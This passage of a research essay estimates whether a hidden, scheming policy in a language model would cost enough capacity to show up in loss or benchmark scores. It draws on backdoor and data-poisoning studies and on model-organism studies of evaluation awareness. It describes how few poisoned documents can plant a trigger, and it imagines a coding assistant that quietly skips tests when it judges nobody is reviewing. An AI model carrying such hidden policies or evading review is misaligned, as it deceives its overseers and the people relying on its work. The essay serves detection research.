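The results of Dag and colleagues are the easiest to compare with these, because they are also differences in loss, from models of 93 to 590 million active parameters. For the second language, the range below uses both their expansion from 12 languages to 200 and their expansion from English alone to 12:

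| Quantity | Loss |
|---|---|
| Cost of a second language, ordinary network | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Cost of a fifty-first language, ordinary network | 0.0006 |
| Cost of a fifty-first language, 32 experts | 0.0001 |
| Standard deviation between runs, 300 million parameters | 0.008 |
| Average gap between two runs, 124 million parameters | 0.011 to 0.016 |

The studies used different text and tokenizers, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable. If a policy used as much capacity as a second language, about four runs with the policy and four without would usually be enough to detect the effect in a model of this size, given a standard deviation of 0.008 between runs. Detecting a policy that used only as much capacity as a fifty-first language would require roughly 3,000 runs of each kind.

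Benchmark scores would be an even poorer guide. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Their accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the training text came in the same order and only the initial weights differed, but their perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable.

A poor result can also be bad luck. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models of between 14 and 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were clear outliers. A developer whose model was slightly worse than expected would have little reason to suspect a hidden policy.

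Comparing matched pairs of models can reduce the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial bracket sequences improves a language model. Over three seeds, the ordinary model's average test score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5. The gain from the bracket sequences was 1.9 points with two of the seeds and 1.7 with the third, so it varied less than the scores did. But this approach requires a matching model known to lack the hidden policy, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

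Larger models may vary less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, while the smallest models' never did. Less variation might make a small cost easier to detect, but the cost in loss also shrinks as models grow.

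### Why a cost too small to detect could still matter

Variation between runs limits what researchers can detect by comparing finished models. But training only makes small changes to one model with a fixed seed, so it doesn't matter that another seed might have led to a slightly better or worse model.

Suppose that weakening a hidden policy slightly would free some capacity and improve the model's predictions. Each batch would, on average, push the parameters slightly toward a weaker policy. Any single batch's push would be mostly noise, but over many batches the noise partly cancels while the consistent part adds up. In a simple model, n steps with a consistent push of size d move the parameters by n·d, and random pushes of size s move them by about √n·s. If d is a hundredth of s, the two movements are equal after 10,000 steps, and the consistent one is ten times as large after a million.

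Training could therefore remove a policy even if no researcher could measure its cost, provided that a series of small improvements leads away from it. A smaller cost would make this take longer. The average push along such a path is the total improvement in loss divided by the path's length, so over the same distance a cost 36 times smaller gives a push 36 times weaker. In the simple model, the number of steps needed for the push to overcome the noise grows with the square of that ratio, so the weaker push needs about 1,300 times as many. If training needed 1,000 steps to start moving away from a policy as costly as a second language, it would need 1.3 million for one as costly as a fifty-first language, which is more than many training runs have.

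## How does a hidden policy differ from a language?

All four estimates assume that a model stores a hidden policy much as it stores a language or a task. At least six differences could make that assumption wrong, three in each direction:

| | A language | A hidden policy | Effect on the policy's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reuse | Many concepts and facts, but few words | The words, facts and skills of the visible policy | Lower |
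| Text needed to learn it | Millions to billions of tokens | Possibly a few hundred documents | Lower |
| Quality that training demands | As high as possible | None while the policy is unused | Lower |
| How the model knows when to use it | The first few words show it | It may depend on subtle signs | Higher |
| Different actions on similar inputs | Rare | Common | Higher |
| Extra computation | Hardly any | Planning and concealment | Higher |

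### Where a hidden policy is cheaper

Most of what a model needs for a new language is specific to that language. In X-MOD, the vocabulary made up three quarters of the parameters that each later language added. An English-speaking assistant with a hidden policy needs no new vocabulary or grammar, and it already has the skills it would use under either policy.

The developers of the Gaperon models, a French-English family with up to 24 billion parameters, deliberately trained them to switch from English to French or German after a certain three-word Latin phrase. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines which attention heads matter most for this switch. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between tokens. The paper compares the top ten heads for the switch with the top ten for the choice of language in ordinary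 text. Depending on the model and language, the two lists shared three to six heads, while chance would give almost no overlap. The trained switch therefore relies partly on parts the model already had. Such reuse is more likely here because the triggered behaviour is itself a change of language, and the paper leaves open whether harmful behaviours also reuse existing parts.

A new behaviour can also require very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that taught them to write gibberish after a particular phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens,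 which is less than half the smallest amount that Chang and colleagues used for a language and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

If the straight line that Fernandes and colleagues fitted holds for such a small share of the training, the estimated rise in the capacity term would fall from 2.3% to below 0.0001%. But this share is far smaller than any they tested, and a rule can take up more capacity than its share of the text suggests. A more complicated policy would probably also need more text. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and don't know whether the number of documents needed grows with complexity.

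The third saving is that a hidden policy could stay crude. Training on French text rewards a model for better French, but a policy that never acts in training gets no reward for improving.

But without that reward, nothing maintains the policy either. When Souly and colleagues taught a language switch to Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and then continued training on ordinary text, the switch slowly weakened. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, enough ordinary examples almost eliminated a trained exception. A schemer with a single policy might not forget it this way, because it would use that policy on every input, including during training.

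### Where a hidden policy is more expensive

A model can recognize French from a few words, and a fixed phrase almost as easily. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how a fixed phrase makes the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model switch to French. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7, out of 32, combine the pieces of the phrase. The middle layers carry the resulting signal forward, and the last layer turns it into French words. The feed-forward part of that last layer accounts for about 63% of the effect, whereas no single head in the early layers accounts for more than about 3%. Recognizing even a fixed phrase therefore takes many heads working together, though they finish early in the network.

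A policy that should act only when nobody is checking can't rely on a single phrase as its cue. It has to decide whether to act by weighing many weak signs, any of which could be misleading.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a condition of this broader kind, teaching Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to add a certain symbol to its answer when a prompt appeared to be a test. Their main training text contained about 90 million tokens, over 200 times as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained. They did not look for the smallest amount that would work, so the ratio may reflect their method more than the difficulty of the condition.

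The second extra demand on capacity arises when two policies require different actions on nearly identical inputs. French and English sentences differ in almost every token, so a network can easily tell them apart. But suppose two inputs have internal representations h and h + δ, where δ is small, and a later layer reads them with weights w. Its outputs differ by w·δ. For that difference to be at least m, w must have length at least m/|δ|, so halving |δ| doubles the minimum length. Large weights also amplify any other activity along the same direction, so the network has to keep that direction fairly free of other uses. This need not take many parameters, but it takes up room in the representation that separating two languages rarely would.

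Trained models can learn such boundaries, with some difficulty. After Pythia learned its language switch, phrases that resembled the trigger phrase sometimes activated it too. Further training on ordinary text almost eliminated these mistakes.

A boundary that depends on meaning seems harder to learn. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to favour aggressive treatments for patients of certain young ages, and included examples with other patients to teach it to limit the exception to the young ones. Across 12 settings of one training method, the models chose the aggressive option for an average of 63% of the young patients and 34% of the others, though it was medically correct for about a quarter of those others. Only two of the 12 settings met the researchers' standard for having learned the exception. The Latin phrase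 worked 98.9% of the time in the Gaperon model. Wang and colleagues used far less training, so the comparison shows only that fine distinctions can be hard to learn, and doesn't measure the capacity they take.

The language measurements also leave out the computation needed for planning and concealment. In most of those experiments, the multilingual and single-language models did the same amount of computation per token, and neither had to decide what to hide. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a schemer would have to divert some of it from its task or write out more reasoning. Writing 50 extra tokens of reasoning for every 1,000 tokens of useful output would take about 5% more computation.

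### A coding assistant with one exception

Imagine a coding assistant that writes tests for all its code, except in projects belonging to one particular company, where it leaves them out. Most of what it needs is already there:

| Step | What the assistant reuses | What it must store anew |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request and the code | Its knowledge of English and of programming languages | Nothing |
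| Recognize the company's projects | Its knowledge of company names, file layouts and copyright notices | Which company counts, and which signs are enough |
| Carry the result to the point where it decides about tests | Its existing layers and attention heads | A signal that reaches this decision |
| Leave out the tests | Its ability to write code with or without them | A link from the signal to the second option |
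| Behave normally everywhere else | Its visible policy | A boundary that excludes similar companies |

A hidden policy could require very little new information. If the assistant can already represent a million different companies, products and topics, 20 bits are enough to identify one, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Choosing one of a thousand habits to change takes another 10 bits, for a total of 30, which is less than a computer normally uses to store four letters.

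A network can't store a rule that compactly, because it has to build the rule out of connections between existing parts. The medical models give a rough upper limit on the size of such a rule. Wang and colleagues froze the original model and trained only an adapter, whose changes can later be added to the original weights. The dimensions of Llama 3.1 imply that the adapter has about 42 million parameters, or 0.5% of the model, which is close to the 0.6% for the narrowest language modules in mmT5. Wang and colleagues did not look for the smallest adapter that would work.

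Now suppose the assistant leaves out tests only when it judges that nobody will review the code. It can't judge this from a company name alone. It has to consider who asked for the code, how the project handles changes and what happened earlier in the task, and it may need to explain the missing tests later. It could store rules for this, which would lengthen the right-hand column, or reason through the situation each time, which would take less storage but more computation. The medical adapter gives no upper limit for either version.

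### Test scores of models trained with an exception

If a second behaviour takes capacity, a model trained to have one should score slightly lower on general tests than a matching ordinary model. Researchers have published such scores since at least 2024, when Hubinger, Denison and colleagues studied models with trained exceptions in *Sleeper Agents*. According to Wang and colleagues, scores in that study rose or fell by 1% to 6% on three tests of knowledge, reading and logic.

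Souly and colleagues studied the most closely matched pair of models. They took Pythia at step 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps, taught it the language switch in five steps and continued with ordinary text for the remaining 995. They compared it with the original Pythia, which shares all but the last 1,000 steps. Across eight tests, accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points, with an average of −0.04. The largest change was on a logic test, where the original model's published score and a repeat measurement differed by 1.5 points.

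*PoisonForge* (2026) covers more models, but its comparisons are less closely matched. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, it compares 12 models with versions trained to behave differently on a chosen task. Across the 36 comparisons, scores changed by an average of 1.0 point in either direction, and by 3.4 at most. Scores rose slightly in 16 cases, about as many as one would expect if the added behavior had no effect and the changes were random.

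The Qwen model with the added symbol shows a clear loss on all four of its tests:

| Test | Number of questions | Ordinary model (%) | Model with the exception (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13,937 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 6,509 | 95.2 | 92.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 85.9 | 81.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 90.6 | 85.2 |

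MMLU has nearly 14,000 questions, so the random choice of questions would typically shift the difference by about 0.35 points, and a drop of 2.5 points is real. But the exception is unlikely to have caused it. Donnelly and colleagues gave the ordinary model up to 16,384 tokens for each answer on these tests and the trained model only 4,096, which may have cut off some of its reasoning. They also compared the trained model with the original Qwen rather than with a copy given the same amount of harmless training.

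Their results suggest that whatever lowered the model's scores was present whether or not it displayed the behaviour. When the instructions gave the model its trained identity, it added the symbol on 99.7% of MMLU questions and scored 88.4%. When the instructions also said that it wasn't being evaluated, it added the symbol on 0.1% and scored 88.5%.

The lack of a matched control can be very misleading. Souly and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 further on 1,000 ordinary examples, and another on 1,000 examples of which 100 taught an exception. They then asked each model 100 questions per test:

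| Test | Original model (%) | Further training, no exception (%) | Further training with an exception (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 95 | 50 | 75 |
| Hard science questions | 84 | 41 | 54 |
| Everyday physics | 76 | 58 | 69 |

The model with the exception scored 20 points lower on the easy questions than the original model, but 25 points higher than the model that had ordinary further training. The exception surely didn't make the model better at science. Souly and colleagues suggest that the second set of examples was more varied, and that both models had partly lost the habit of answering with a letter. The choice of training examples mattered much more here than any capacity the exception took up.

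The training method matters too. Wang and colleagues studied 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. Those models had learned by imitating example answers, which reduced the quality of their conversation to 85.7% of the ordinary model's. When Wang and colleagues taught the same rules to fresh copies by showing them pairs of better and worse answers, much of the loss disappeared. Both versions held the same rules, so storing the rules can't have caused the part of the loss that disappeared.

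In one of their medical models, they could also shrink every weight change by a fifth without weakening the exception. Shrinking the changes further restored more of the model's medical accuracy but eventually weakened the exception too.

General knowledge tests may miss harm to other abilities. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, examined several collections of models trained to have unusual traits. Most kept their MMLU scores but got worse at following instructions and predicting web text, and their preferences became less consistent. One reader replied that most of this evidence was weak, because a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. A developer of one collection attributed some of the failures to training those models without written reasoning. The results are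 a reason to use a wider range of tests, but the harm could again come from the training method.

### Could the tests detect a cost of the estimated size?

To compare these scores with the estimates, suppose that a model with ten times the parameters scores 10 points higher on a typical test. This figure is illustrative, and the true one varies between tests. A policy that takes up as much capacity as a second language effectively removes about 15% of the parameters, which would lower the score by 0.7 points. One that takes up as much as a fifty-first language effectively removes about 0.5%, which would lower it by 0.02 points.

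The Pythia comparison could probably have detected the larger loss, an average of 0.7 points, because the spread among the eight changes suggests that their average is accurate to within about 0.2 points. The measured loss was 0.04. However, the model learned its exception very late, when it had little left to learn that the exception could displace. A policy present from early in training might cause a larger loss.

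None of the tests could detect a loss of 0.02 points. With MMLU scores like Qwen's, detecting it would take well over 10 million questions if the two models made their mistakes independently. A single *PoisonForge* score typically changes by about 50 times that loss. These results are equally compatible with a loss of a fraction of a percent and with no loss.

The behaviours in these models are also much simpler than scheming. Each model links a recognizable condition to a fairly fixed response, such as switching language or adding a symbol. None of them has to work out what its developers can observe, choose when to act or keep up a plan over a long task. A schemer that stored separate rules for all of that would need more capacity than these models do. One that reasoned it out would need extra computation when it ran, which none of these scores measures.
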